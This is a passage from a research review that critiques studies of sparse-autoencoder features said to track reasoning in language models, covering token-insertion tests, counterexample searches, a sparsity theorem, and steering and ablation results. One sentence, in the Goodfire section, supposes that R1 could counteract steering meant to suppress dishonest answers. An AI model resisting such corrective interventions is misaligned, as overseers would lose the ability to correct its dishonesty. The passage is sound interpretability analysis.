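| Token-driven | 0.8 or more | 46 | 25 |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 12 | 14 |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 19 | 20 |
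| Context-dependent | below 0.2 | 23 | 41 |

Taking the best of eight attempts could exaggerate the effect, but few features would reach a d of 0.2 by luck, because with 500 texts on each side, chance typically moves d by only about 0.06.

Ma and colleagues ran the test in 22 configurations, which differ in the model, layer, set of reasoning traces or statistic for ranking candidates. In the 14 main configurations, 45% to 90% of the candidates reached a d of at least 0.2. The other eight, which cover three older ordinary models and two alternative rankings, widen the range to between 43% and 96%. These percentages include small effects, and only 23% to 66% of the candidates in the main configurations are token-driven in the full sense.

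On the mathematics problems, inserting a few tokens changes these features in the R1 distillation more than a whole passage of reasoning does. The average d is 0.90 for the insertions and 0.68 for the difference between reasoning traces and ordinary text. On the general questions, the insertions have the smaller effect, with an average d of 0.52 compared with 0.78 for the traces.

In one layer of Gemma 3 12B, the candidate features' median raw activation is 26 on ordinary text, 69 after insertion and 144 on reasoning traces, so for a more typical feature the inserted tokens close only about a third of the gap. The averages are 417, 550 and 558, which suggests a nearly complete match, but a few very strong features dominate them.

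### Searching for counterexamples

Inserting a few tokens can't rule out that a context-dependent feature responds to something larger, such as a sentence pattern or a formal style. Ma and colleagues therefore had Gemini 3 Pro look for texts on which these features fail.

Gemini first receives the feature's top tokens and several passages that strongly activate it, and proposes what pattern the feature detects. It then writes five texts that have the pattern but no reasoning, and five paraphrases of the activating passages that keep the reasoning but change the wording. A text without reasoning counts as a false positive if its activation is more than half the maximum activation on the reasoning passages. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its activation stays below 5% of that maximum. The search runs for up to ten rounds and stops early once it has three false positives and three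 false negatives. Gemini then classifies the feature as genuine or not, based on all the evidence.

Feature 4010 in Gemma 3 4B, for example, appears to be only a phrase detector. On a problem in which Olivia has 7 marbles and finds 2 more, it activates at the "I" in "First, I need to". It activates just as strongly on a sentence about wiping crumbs off a table that opens with the same words. It barely activates on a paraphrase that does the same addition but begins "Start by noting the 7 marbles Olivia has originally".

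None of the 248 features that went through the search in the main configurations passed, and neither did any of the 126 cases in the other eight configurations. About three quarters of the searches finished within two rounds, but this figure covers 153 features instead of 248, and Ma and colleagues don't explain the difference.

The result is less complete for the R1 distillation. The search covered at most 20 features per configuration, so it tested 20 of the 23 context-dependent features from the mathematics problems and 20 of the 41 from the general questions. If exactly one of those 41 were genuine, a random sample of 20 would miss it about half the time. Gemini also reported high confidence less often for this model. Overall it did so for 236 of 248 verdicts, and six of the other twelve were for the R1 distillation on mathematics problems.

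### Why sparsity could favor a cue

Ma and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to expect such results. In their simplified model, an activation on reasoning text has two parts:

h = a · v₁ + b · g

The first part is a cue that recurs in many traces, such as the word "wait". It always lies along the same direction, v₁, with strength a. The second part, b · g, is the content that differs from one argument to the next. It is random and spreads evenly over m other directions, and the average squared length of g is 1. The dictionary is ideal, with one feature for each of these directions, all at right angles to one another. The feature strengths z are the ones that minimize the usual sum of reconstruction error and L1 penalty:

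‖h − Wz‖² + λ Σ |zᵢ|

Here W holds the feature directions. Because they are at right angles, each feature's strength can be found separately. If the activation has size x along a direction, the best strength z minimizes (x − z)² + λ|z|. For x above λ/2, setting the slope to zero gives z = x − λ/2. If x is within λ/2 of zero, the best z is 0. The penalty therefore shrinks each component toward zero by λ/2 and removes any component smaller than that.

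Let a = 1, b = 1 and λ = 0.2, so the penalty subtracts 0.1 and leaves the cue with a strength of 0.9. The content has the same energy (squared length) as the cue on average, but it is spread across many directions. With 100 directions, a typical component has size 1/√100 = 0.1, equal to the cutoff, and about 68% of the components become zero. With 900 directions, the typical size is 0.033, and 99.7% become zero.

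The theorem puts an upper limit on the content energy that survives, on average:

recovered energy ≤ b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, where u = λ√m / (2b)

| Directions of content (m) | u | Upper limit | Exact value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| 900 | 3 | 0.003 | 0.0004 |

The exact values, which come from a formula in the proof, show that the limit is loose. On the same scale, the cue keeps 0.9² = 0.81 of its energy. So although the dictionary in this model has a feature for every part of the content, it drops nearly all of the content when that content is varied enough.

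A second theorem covers TopK dictionaries. With k = 10 and 900 content directions, the features recover at most 19% of the content energy. Neither proof covers JumpReLU, the method behind the Gemma 3 dictionaries in 12 of the 14 main configurations. However, JumpReLU's threshold would also delete small components.

More importantly, the mathematics doesn't require v₁ to stand for a word. If a model represents "this result needs rechecking" along the same direction every time, that state is also a stable, one-dimensional signal, and the same proof implies that the dictionary keeps it. The theorem therefore explains why an SAE would lose the particulars of an argument, but not whether the part it keeps is a word or a state. It also assumes a dictionary fixed in advance, while a real SAE learns its directions and could give a common combination its own feature. Ma and colleagues use the theorem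 as motivation for their tests, which seems appropriate.

### Weak points in the tests

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their three criteria are strict, but a narrow feature could meet them. The paraphrases are based on the passages where the feature is most active, so a backtracking feature doesn't have to be active on reasoning without backtracking to pass. A feature that responds partly to the word "wait" and partly to a change of plan would probably fail, and Ma and colleagues accept that their tests don't rule out such mixed features.

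The counterexamples vary in quality. In one activating passage, the writer plans an answer about the ethics of AI and decides to look at training data first. The supposed paraphrase drops the planning and states only that ethical risks are most prominent during data collection, so a feature for planning should not activate on it. Some of the texts "without reasoning" do contain reasoning. In one, the writer works out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom by looking for pre-drilled holes. These flaws don't change the verdict on the phrase detectors, whose clean counterexamples are convincing. But the published examples come from a single configuration of Gemma 3 4B, so it is hard to tell how many verdicts on the R1 distillation depend on weak counterexamples.

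Ma and colleagues don't report running the tests on any feature already known to be sound, and this lack of a control is probably the most serious gap. For example, inserting "simmer" and "tablespoon" into a news story would likely activate a cooking feature, and the injection test would then class that feature as token-driven. Few people would conclude that the feature has nothing to do with cooking, because a text conveys its subject through its words. A language model given ten rounds might also find a paraphrased recipe that doesn't activate the feature. If well-understood features fail at similar rates, the result of zero out of 248 mostly reflects the tests. Testing random features from the same dictionaries, and inserting random tokens, would also help show whether 45% to 90% is a high rate.

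The reasoning texts are short, and they may all come from the start of a trace. Ma and colleagues describe them as "chunked" in one place and "truncated" in another. If they kept only the first 64 tokens of each trace, the candidates come from the part where a model restates the question and sets out a plan, and where backtracking would be rare. That would fit the confounds they found, many of which are openers like "Let's break down" and "We are given".

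Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the ordinary text may contain implicit reasoning, so a feature that tracks reasoning in any wording may never have become a candidate. They also didn't test features chosen by other rules, such as the 46 that Galichin and colleagues selected with ReasonScore and manual review. Those features may well have the same weakness, because ReasonScore starts from a list of words, but this would have to be tested separately.

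Only two of the 22 configurations involve a reasoning model, and both use the same layer of the same distilled model. The evidence that contrast with web text finds mostly phrase and style detectors is therefore strong for ordinary models, suggestive for distilled reasoning models, and absent for full reasoning models.

### Reasoning outside single features

Ma and colleagues do not rule out that a model spreads its reasoning over many features, none of which would pass their test alone. Some evidence suggests that activations contain more information about reasoning than these candidate features do. Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, had GPT-5 label passages of reasoning traces with one of eight operations, such as recalling a formula, deduction or arithmetic. They then fitted a probe to predict the label from the reasoning model's activations.

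For the reasoning model Qwen3-8B, the probe scores a passage with the right operation above one with a different operation 93.7% of the time. A classifier that uses only which words a passage contains reaches 84.9%. The probe still reaches 91.9% on passages with vocabulary typical of a competing operation. Jeong and colleagues also found that the activations for identical tokens in different operations are mostly mixed together in the early layers and separate by operation in the middle ones.

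The same word can have a different internal representation depending on the reasoning around it. This doesn't contradict the results on SAE features, because a probe may combine many directions to fit the labels, while each candidate feature has to succeed on its own. Jeong and colleagues did not use a dictionary, so their experiment can't show whether the information is spread over several features or lies along a direction that a typical dictionary lacks. They did find that the signal is spread over the tokens of a passage, which supports Yang and colleagues' argument for studying whole steps.

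The word classifier is a weak baseline for the probe because it ignores word order and everything before the passage, while the activations reflect both. The earlier text matters: when Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a passage from drawing on the 30 tokens before it, its activation matched the operation less well. GPT-5 assigned the labels by reading the text, so a classifier that read the whole trace might do as well as the probe. Those labels agreed with the majority of human annotators on only 64 of 84 sampled passages. Probes can also pick up surface properties, as in the finding that gives *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) its title.

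### When the word marks a real change

The best defense of word-linked features is that the word itself may be part of the reasoning. When a model writes "wait", something inside it made that word likely, and the word then affects what follows. A feature that activates there could mark a real change in the model's state, even if paraphrasing the text stops the feature from activating.

Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, examined the internal state that precedes "wait" in the R1 distillation of Llama. They used a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that learns a single dictionary for two models, to compare the distilled model with its base. They cut reasoning traces off just before a "wait" and estimated how much each of the 32,768 features contributed to the probability that "wait" would come next. They kept the 50 features that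 raise this probability most and the 50 that lower it most.

The timing supports the view that the features follow the reasoning, because a feature that is active before the word can't be a reaction to it. Troitskii and colleagues then strengthened the features one at a time as the model looked for three prime numbers that add up to 100. When they strengthened some features, the model returned to its first approach, brought up loosely related knowledge or expressed doubt.

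But most of the interesting behavior came from features that make "wait" less likely. Many of those that make it more likely produced "wait" over and over, and Troitskii and colleagues guess that these contribute to the word itself and perhaps nothing else. Even the doubt soon turned into repetitions of "I don't know". All these continuations come from one prompt, so they show that features near a "wait" can redirect a trace, but not how often they do.

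Ma and colleagues have a reply to evidence of this type. Strengthening a pure "wait" detector would make the model write "wait", and the model would then often recheck its work because it learned to do so after that word. The rechecking would be real, but the feature would contain no information about it. Their own injection test has the opposite limitation, since it measures what activates a feature and not what the feature does. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove for a broad class of selection scores that what activates a feature can differ from what it does.

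How much a "wait" means also depends on the model. Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) compared two distilled reasoning models based on the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen model in *Oops, Wait*. DeepSeek's distillation was trained on about 800,000 samples, and s1.1-32B on about 1,000 R1 traces. They stopped each trace at many points and measured the probability that the model would answer correctly there. In successful traces, this probability usually jumps at one point instead of rising steadily.

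Both models often write "wait" before the jump. A "wait" from DeepSeek's distillation is about four times as likely as one from the model trained on 1,000 examples to precede a rise of more than 80 percentage points within the next 384 tokens. The model trained on 1,000 examples writes about one and a half times as many of them, but seems to have learned less well when to use the word.

Hwang and colleagues also prevented the models from writing words that are more common in wrong solutions, such as "wait" and "alternatively". Averaged over AIME 2024, GPQA Diamond and MATH, the score of DeepSeek's distillation fell from 81.0% to 77.3%, while the other model's score rose slightly, from 70.2% to 71.2%. These results fit the idea that such words help DeepSeek's distillation solve problems but are closer to a habit in the other model. They don't prove it, because the main comparison is correlational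 and there is no baseline for other words at similar points before the jump.

None of this shows that any particular SAE feature tracks reasoning, but it suggests a fairer test than inserting "wait" into web text. One could collect many cases where a reasoning model writes "wait" unprompted, and separate those where it then changes its approach from those where it continues as before. A feature that is equally active in both groups follows the word, while one that is more active before real changes carries information that the word alone does not.

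### Good reasoning or a finished answer

Like wording, the completeness of a solution can be mistaken for reasoning. Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, used the rewards from reinforcement learning as ready-made labels for good and bad reasoning, and found that the labels mostly reflect whether a solution is finished.

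The researchers started with a public collection of reasoning attempts with rewards between −1 and 3. After removing very short or garbled text, they selected 1,000 attempts with a reward of at least 2.0 as good reasoning and 1,000 with a reward of at most 0.5 as bad. They ran all 2,000 through Llama-3.1-8B, which is not a reasoning model, and trained a new dictionary of 16,384 features on its layer 22 activations. The training objective was standard, so the reward only determined which texts were included.

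Nagilla and colleagues used the silhouette score to test whether the features separate the two groups. It compares how close each example is to its own group and to the other one. A score near 1 means two tight, distant clusters, and a score near 0 means the groups overlap. With all features, the score was 0.005. They then kept only the features that individually distinguished good from bad, projected the examples onto a two-dimensional map and got 0.79. This second score is less impressive than it looks because they had chosen those features for separating the same 2,000 examples.

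A simple look at the text accounts for much of the difference:

| Property | Good | Bad |
|---|---|---|
| Has a final answer in a box | 99% | 69% |
| Properly closes the reasoning section | 100% | 83% |
| Median length in words | 1,211 | 453 |

An attempt that stops before giving an answer usually earns a low reward even if its steps are sound, so the labels confound completion with sound reasoning. A classifier that uses only length, whether the section is closed and whether there is a boxed answer reaches an AUC of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A classifier that uses the text's words and short phrases reaches about 0.83, or 0.75 on held-out examples.

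Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the separation is largely between complete and incomplete solutions. Their results better support a slightly different conclusion: these attempts can be sorted fairly well without judging any step of the reasoning, and completeness is the clearest of several ways to do it. The text classifier does almost as well after they remove the words and symbols that mark an answer, so the good and bad attempts must also differ in other vocabulary, perhaps because they deal with different problems. The 0.70 is also uncertain, with a spread of 0.20 between rounds of testing.

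Nagilla and colleagues also applied a public SAE for the same model, trained on ordinary text. It barely separated the groups, with a silhouette score of 0.012 for all features and 0.02 for the 50 that differed most. The 0.79 therefore depends on training a dictionary on these very examples. Training one the same way on unselected attempts would show whether the reward selection matters or only the type of text, but they leave that test for later.

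Steering vectors, which researchers often make by subtracting average activations on failures from those on successes, can have the same problem. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), models judged whether one statement follows from another or contradicts it. On the contradictions, success almost always meant answering "contradiction" and failure meant answering "entailment", so the steering vector largely captured a preference for one label. The natural remedy is to balance the groups. For reward labels, that would mean comparing solutions with correct and wrong answers to the same problems, using only finished solutions of similar length. Even then, a solution with a wrong answer could be a good argument with one slip at the end.

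## What happens when a feature is strengthened or suppressed

Researchers use a selection rule and a set of example texts to guess what a feature does, then test the guess with steering and ablation. If steering reliably changes the output, the feature's direction can influence the model, but this doesn't show that the model relies on the feature when nobody intervenes.

*When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) uses a stricter definition of representation, taken from the philosopher Freiesleben. A part of a model represents a concept if it becomes active when the concept is present, and if changing that part changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. A part that represents addition would be active whenever the model adds, and the model could no longer add without it. Strengthening a feature tests only part of this definition. The result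 is stronger evidence if strengthening other features by the same amount has less effect, and if removing the feature at its usual strength harms the model's performance.

### Accuracy and trace length

Galichin and colleagues tested whether their candidate features improve the R1 distillation of Llama. They first tried ten features on MATH-500 with multipliers (γ) from 1 to 8. Values from 1 to 3 worked best, and they chose 2.

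They then ran all 46 features on MATH-500. Nine raised accuracy by at least half a point, 29 made little difference or lowered it by up to 2 points, and eight lowered it by up to 4. They kept the nine, added feature 3942 because it made traces much shorter at little cost, and ran these ten on AIME 2024, MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond. The model answered each question four times, and the most common answer counted. Their table of results covers seven of the ten features. The numbers in parentheses are average trace lengths in thousands of tokens:

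| Feature strengthened | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% (12.4) | 93.2% (3.9) | 50.0% (7.9) |
| 61104 | 66.7% (12.0) | 95.0% (3.6) | 53.0% (7.5) |
| 16441 | 60.0% (14.0) | 95.0% (4.1) | 54.0% (8.3) |
| 25953 | 60.0% (12.8) | 94.2% (4.2) | 53.0% (8.1) |
| 4395 | 56.7% (14.7) | 95.4% (4.1) | 52.0% (8.5) |
| 46691 | 56.7% (14.0) | 94.2% (4.2) | 54.0% (8.0) |
| 16778 | 56.7% (14.1) | 94.0% (4.7) | 51.0% (9.0) |
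| 3942 | 56.7% (11.1) | 93.0% (3.4) | 46.5% (6.7) |

Six of these features raise accuracy on all three tests. The largest gain, 13.4 points on AIME, sounds impressive, but it means only 20 correct answers out of 30 instead of 16. The standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two such scores, is

√(0.533 × 0.467 / 30 + 0.667 × 0.333 / 30) ≈ 0.125

or 12.5 points. The gain is therefore about one standard error, which could easily be luck.

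This calculation treats the two runs as independent, although both used the same problems. A paired comparison would count how many problems changed from wrong to right and how many changed from right to wrong. In the best case, the steered model gained four correct answers and lost none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all four changes would go the same way by chance one time in eight. The evidence would be weaker if the model gained six and lost two.

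AIME scores also vary between runs of the same model. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) lists 25 runs of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B on the same AIME problems, with scores from 60.0% to 80.0% and a standard deviation of about 6 points. Two runs with that much noise would differ by 13 points or more roughly one time in nine. Voting over four answers should reduce the noise somewhat, but feature 61104 also had the best AIME score in the table, and the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

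The gains on the other tests are no more certain. The best gain on GPQA Diamond is 4 points, which is eight of 198 questions, or 0.8 standard errors. The best on MATH-500 is 2.2 points, which is 11 problems, or 1.5 standard errors. Galichin and colleagues also used MATH-500 to choose the nine features and the steering strength, so it isn't an independent test of either. Only those nine of the 46 features raised the MATH-500 score by half a point, which is two or three problems. If none of the features had any effect, about a third would still have raised it that much by chance. Most of the features were probably neutral or slightly harmful at this strength.

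The gains on AIME and GPQA Diamond are some evidence that steering helps, because so many features produced them and neither benchmark was used to select the features. But every row is compared with the same unsteered run. Even steering with feature 3942, which lowers the other two scores, yields one more correct answer on AIME, so the unsteered run may have scored a little low there by chance.

The unsteered scores are also labeled inconsistently. In the experiment that banned the ten reasoning words, Galichin and colleagues give the same three scores and trace lengths for the normal model, but label them as single attempts instead of majority votes over four. One of the labels is probably wrong. If the unsteered scores come from single attempts and the steered ones from votes, some of the gain comes from voting. DeepSeek's own results don't show which label is right, because the unsteered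 score of 53.3% on AIME is close to DeepSeek's single-attempt score (50.4%), while the 93.2% on MATH-500 is well above it (89.1%).

Galichin and colleagues conclude that strengthening certain features prolongs the model's thinking and goes along with better performance. But strengthening feature 61104, their example of an uncertainty feature, gives the best AIME score with slightly shorter traces than normal on all three tests. Strengthening feature 16778 gives the longest traces on MATH-500 and GPQA Diamond but the smallest gains of the six features on both. Trace length is easier to change than accuracy, and a longer trace is poor evidence of better reasoning.

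In one example with extra text, the models are asked how many r's are in "strawberry". The normal model lists the letters, finds r in third, eighth and ninth place, and answers three. The steered model spells the word repeatedly, switches between two and three, mentions the pronunciation, and eventually also answers three.

### A large loss in an ordinary model

Ma and colleagues ran a smaller steering experiment on Gemma 3 12B, an ordinary model. They took the three features that best separated the s1K-1.1 mathematics traces from web text, again set γ to 2, and measured accuracy on AIME and GPQA:

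| Feature strengthened | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |
| 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |

They describe these results as minimal changes or degradations. "Minimal" fits feature 578, but the fall on GPQA from 37.9% to 13.6% is large and, assuming they used the 198 Diamond questions, almost six standard errors. Guessing among GPQA's four options would score about 25%, so a score of 13.6% suggests that the model often failed to give a usable answer, as one would expect if the intervention broke it.

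The two experiments differ too much for this result to count as a failed replication of the gains in the distilled model. Galichin and colleagues steered a model that already writes long traces, using a dictionary trained partly on such traces. They tuned the strength on that model, and before the final tests they discarded most features that didn't help on MATH-500. Ma and colleagues steered an ordinary model with a dictionary trained on general text, took the top three features from a different selection rule, and tried a single strength. Both used γ = 2, but that doesn't make the interventions equally strong. A few candidate features in Gemma 3 12B are very strong, and steering with one at twice its maximum may overwhelm everything else in the activation.

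Ma and colleagues don't treat these losses as evidence that the features are unrelated to reasoning, and they wouldn't have treated gains as evidence that the features are related to it. They cite earlier work in which simple changes to the wording of a trace improved scores on such tests. Their caution seems right for both experiments. Accuracy can also fall just because the push disrupts parts of the activation unrelated to the feature's usual role.

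### Comparison with random features

Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, report a much larger improvement from strengthening a conversational feature in the R1 distillation of Llama, and compare it with the effect of random features. They were testing part of their broader argument, which is that traces from models like the full R1 resemble a discussion among several voices that question and correct each other, and that this structure helps the models solve problems.

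Kim and colleagues used a layer 15 dictionary of 32,768 features, which they describe as trained on general text. For each feature, a language model estimated how often the setting was a conversation, based on about 50 passages where the feature was active. They then looked for features that were mostly conversational and usually active within the first four tokens of a sentence, and picked feature 30939, which marks surprise or realization and is active on words like "Oh!". About 66% of its activity occurs in conversation, and it is active on about one token in 6,000.

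The test was Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. On 1,024 problems, adding the feature's direction with a coefficient of 10 at every step raised accuracy from 27.1% to 54.8%. This gain is about 13 standard errors, too large to be due to chance. A coefficient of −10 lowered accuracy to 23.8%, a drop of less than two standard errors.

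Kim and colleagues compared 300 random conversational features with 300 random non-conversational ones, testing each on 16 problems. They scaled each intervention to twice the feature's maximum activation. The conversational features improved accuracy by 4.2 points more on average than the others, and feature 30939 improved it by far more than either group's average. This rules out the explanation that any intervention of this size would have the same effect.

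The experiment doesn't show that feature 30939 is unique. A score from 16 problems moves in steps of 6.25 points and has a standard error of about 11 points, so the experiment can compare group averages but can't reliably identify other features that work just as well. The conversational features also had to be active near the start of a sentence, so the two groups differ in position as well as subject. Pushing the model toward sentence openers might prompt new attempts whether or not the words are conversational.

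Countdown also rewards repeated attempts, because the player can check any result against the target at once. A model that keeps saying "Oh!" and trying another combination should therefore do well. Steering added 5.8 such checks per trace but only 0.9 explicit changes of approach. Using a statistical model, Kim and colleagues attribute about 22% of the total effect on accuracy to checking and three other strategies. They call the remaining 78% "direct", meaning only that it didn't pass through the four measured strategies. The scoring may also have been lenient, because it compared the final value with the target, and an equation that used a number twice might have passed.

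Kim and colleagues also found that steered traces activated several hundred more features related to personality or expertise, even after they adjusted for length. They take this as support for the idea of many voices. Some of the increase could have a more direct cause, since adding a direction to layer 15 can also activate similar features in that layer's dictionary.

The Countdown result is the strongest evidence here that a single feature can change how well a distilled model performs. It is weaker evidence about what the model normally does, because the experiment adds a rare feature at every token. Steering with a negative coefficient has the same limitation, because it subtracts the feature at every token, even where the feature is inactive. Ablation would be a better test of whether the model needs the feature.

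### Suppressing features

Two studies removed features to see whether reasoning suffers, and both found large effects. He, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, compared activations under two kinds of prompt, one asking for the answer directly and one asking the model to think step by step. They picked the features that differed most at the first token of the response. In Qwen3-4B, prompted to reason, they then subtracted the contributions of the top 25 throughout the prompt and the response:

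| Test | Normal accuracy | Suppressed | Normal length (tokens) | Suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 61.1% | 12.1% | 421 | 479 |
| Logic puzzles (BIG-Bench Hard) | 98.8% | 62.8% | 458 | 401 |
| GPQA Diamond | 18.8% | 21.7% | 510 | 476 |

Since accuracy on GSM8K collapsed while the responses stayed long, He and colleagues conclude that writing at length isn't enough for reliable reasoning. That is plausible, but a token limit may have caused some of the collapse. The normal GPQA responses score below chance and average 510 tokens with a standard deviation of only 12, which suggests that a limit of about 512 tokens cut most of them off. If the same limit applied to GSM8K, the responses generated with the feature suppressed, which were longer, would more often have been cut off before the answer.

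The logic puzzles give cleaner evidence, because accuracy fell by 36 points even though the responses became shorter. But the comparison is with normal reasoning, not with removing 25 other features of similar strength, so general damage to the model could also explain the drop.

In *Thinking vs. NoThinking*, Cheng, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied the 7-billion-parameter R1 distillation of Qwen in two modes. In Thinking mode, the model writes its usual trace. In NoThinking mode, they force the trace to stay empty, so the model goes straight to the written solution. They trained a separate layer 13 dictionary for each mode, with 65,536 features and 20 active per token.

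In each mode, the strongest feature has nearly the same strength on easy and hard problems. Feature 4416, the strongest in Thinking mode, averages 75.2 on easy problems, 72.8 on AIME and 73.9 on olympiad problems. It is often active during trial and error, at phrases like "Let's see", and also during ordinary calculation. Feature 10770, the strongest in NoThinking mode, also varies little, from 60.5 to 59.5. It is mostly active on LaTeX, the code for typesetting formulas.

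Cheng and colleagues nevertheless describe Thinking as a stable process and NoThinking as one that adapts to difficulty. They base this on the 100 tokens with the strongest activations. In Thinking mode, feature 4416 accounts for 82% of these tokens on easy problems and 100% on hard ones. In NoThinking mode, feature 10770's share rises from 37% to 100%. But the easy set has 40 problems and the hard set has 503. The strongest feature tends to fill more of the top 100 when there is more text to draw from, so the rise could come from the hard set's larger size instead of its difficulty.

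Direct comparisons between the modes are uncertain because each has its own dictionary. Feature 4416 in one does not correspond to feature 4416 in the other, and the dictionaries differ in training text, amount of training and possibly scale. Cheng and colleagues call Thinking the sparser mode, but both dictionaries keep 20 features per token, so "sparser" can't mean that fewer features are active on each token. One dictionary trained on both modes would allow a fairer comparison.

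They then suppressed three Thinking features, one at a time and only inside the trace. They chose the three with the most total activity on the easy problems, without asking first whether these had anything to do with reasoning. The densities in this table are changes per 1,000 tokens:

| Effect of suppression | 28634 | 4416 | 8893 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words such as "wait" and "let me" | +34.2 | −19.4 | −4.3 |
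| LaTeX formulas | −40.3 | −35.2 | −29.5 |
| Solutions that keep a boxed final answer | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Output length | +454% | +410% | +107% |
| Variety of words | −63% | −37% | −42% |

Cheng and colleagues interpret the lost formatting as a sign that reasoning and mathematical notation share features. They think the model extends its trace to compensate for its main line of reasoning being blocked.

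A simpler reading is that the model got stuck in loops. With feature 28634 suppressed, the output is about five and a half times as long and much more repetitive. A model that repeats itself may never reach the boxed answer at the end of its solution. The increase in "wait" and similar words could come from a few repeated phrases. Removing one of the most active features in a layer disturbs the model a lot, and removing a feature for punctuation or common grammar might have the same effect. The results show that the model needs these features to write properly, but not that it needs them for reasoning in particular.

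### Timing and strength

The effect of steering also depends on when it starts. Researchers usually steer from the first token of a response, but Goodfire found that this failed in R1, the only full reasoning model among these experiments. Steering worked only when it started after the model had written an opening like "Okay, so the user has asked a question about…".

More than 95% of R1's English traces begin with "Okay,". Goodfire suggests that such openings were so common in training that R1 treats them as part of the prompt. Language models often have attention sinks, which are tokens with unusually strong activations. Goodfire normally sees them at the start of a response, but in R1 they also appear near the end of the opening phrase, as if the response began there, which gives the explanation some support. A researcher who steers R1 only at its first few tokens could therefore wrongly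 conclude that a feature has no effect.

Ordinary models behave differently. He and colleagues strengthened a single feature at the first step of the response and left every later step alone. The prompt asked for a direct answer, but the models often began to work through the problem anyway. On GSM8K, accuracy came close to that of step-by-step prompting in several models. Average response lengths in tokens are in parentheses:

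| Model | Direct answer | Direct answer, steered | Step-by-step prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.5% (17) | 73.3% (83) | 79.3% (234) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.7% (12) | 88.8% (53) | 96.1% (268) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 8.4% (6) | 74.0% (243) | 78.1% (193) |

These gains are large because the baseline is so low. A model that answers in six tokens has no room for intermediate steps, and steering makes it write some. When the prompt already asked for reasoning, the same steering added at most 5 points on GSM8K. He and colleagues therefore describe the feature as triggering reasoning rather than improving it once it has started. A feature they chose using GSM8K also helped on logic puzzles but brought little or no benefit on GPQA, where step-by-step prompting didn't help most of the models either.

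They also checked whether the feature responds only to the style of the text. When they asked Llama 3.1 8B to restate the problem using words like "First" and "Therefore" but without reasoning, the feature was less active than under a direct prompt. This is good evidence that the feature doesn't simply respond to such words, though the test covered only one feature and one such prompt.

Whether the dictionary is essential may depend on the model. He et al. also tried a plain steering vector, the average difference between activations under the two prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, this vector reached 68.4% on GSM8K, nearly as high as the feature. In Gemma 3 4B, it reached only 16.2%, compared with 74.0% for the feature.

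Goodfire also found that strengthening a feature further doesn't always increase its effect. Strengthening a feature too much usually makes an ordinary model fixate on the concept and then become incoherent. With some features, R1 instead returned to its original behavior first, and became incoherent only when the feature was strengthened even more. Goodfire's examples include a division feature, used on the question "What is 1024 times 2?", and a feature for answering quickly.

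Goodfire hypothesizes that R1 detects that its activations are in a confused state and corrects course, perhaps because its training rewarded recovery from failed approaches. If so, the model may also counteract steering meant to suppress dishonest answers. A more mundane possibility is that later layers respond to a feature only within a certain range. Goodfire says it hasn't studied either observation systematically, so both are preliminary.

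Steering also has limits in the distilled model, although no such return to normal has been shown there. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy on Countdown dropped at coefficients of 15 and −15, and they left those settings out of their main analysis. A test at one strength can miss a feature that works at another, which is another reason not to draw strong conclusions from three Gemma features at γ = 2.

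### Which features respond to steering

Finding the right strength can take trial and error, so it would help to know in advance which features will respond. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) tried to predict this from the dictionary itself. They studied refusals rather than reasoning, mostly in ordinary models. For each feature, they searched coefficients up to 20 for the smallest one that raised the refusal rate on 100 safety-related prompts by at least 10 percentage points.

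Some features never got there. The share varied widely by model and layer:

| Model and layer | Features that never reached the threshold |
|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 12% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 27% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layers 15 and 23 | 0% |

These shares cover only features that Khan and colleagues had already selected because they were more active on safety-related prompts and had some effect on the output. The share would presumably be much higher among all features in a dictionary. The scoring detected refusals by matching set phrases such as "I cannot". It missed over 40% of refusals in a check, so some features may have crossed the threshold without being counted.

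In the Gemma and Llama models, features with many similar neighbors tended to need smaller steering coefficients. For each feature, Khan and colleagues averaged the cosine similarity between its direction and those of its 50 nearest neighbors. The rank correlation between this average and the required coefficient was −0.55 in Gemma 2 9B at layer 20, but only about −0.2 in Llama. The average is therefore useful for deciding which features to try first, but it doesn't predict the coefficient itself.

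The likely reason is that pushing an activation along one direction also moves it along similar ones. In the miniature dictionary from earlier, d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.6, 0.8) have a cosine similarity of 0.8. Adding 5 × d₃ to an activation therefore raises the score for d₂ by 5 × 0.8 = 4. If both features promote refusals, their effects add up. Khan and colleagues found that the neighbors of easily steered features were more than three times as closely aligned with the general direction for refusal as the neighbors of features that were hard to steer.

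The same may apply to reasoning features. Some of the effect may come from a dozen similar features when a push along a "reflection" feature makes a model recheck its work, and attributing the whole effect to that one feature would then overstate its role. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) applies the same fact to steering and finds that combining similar features works better than selecting them singly.

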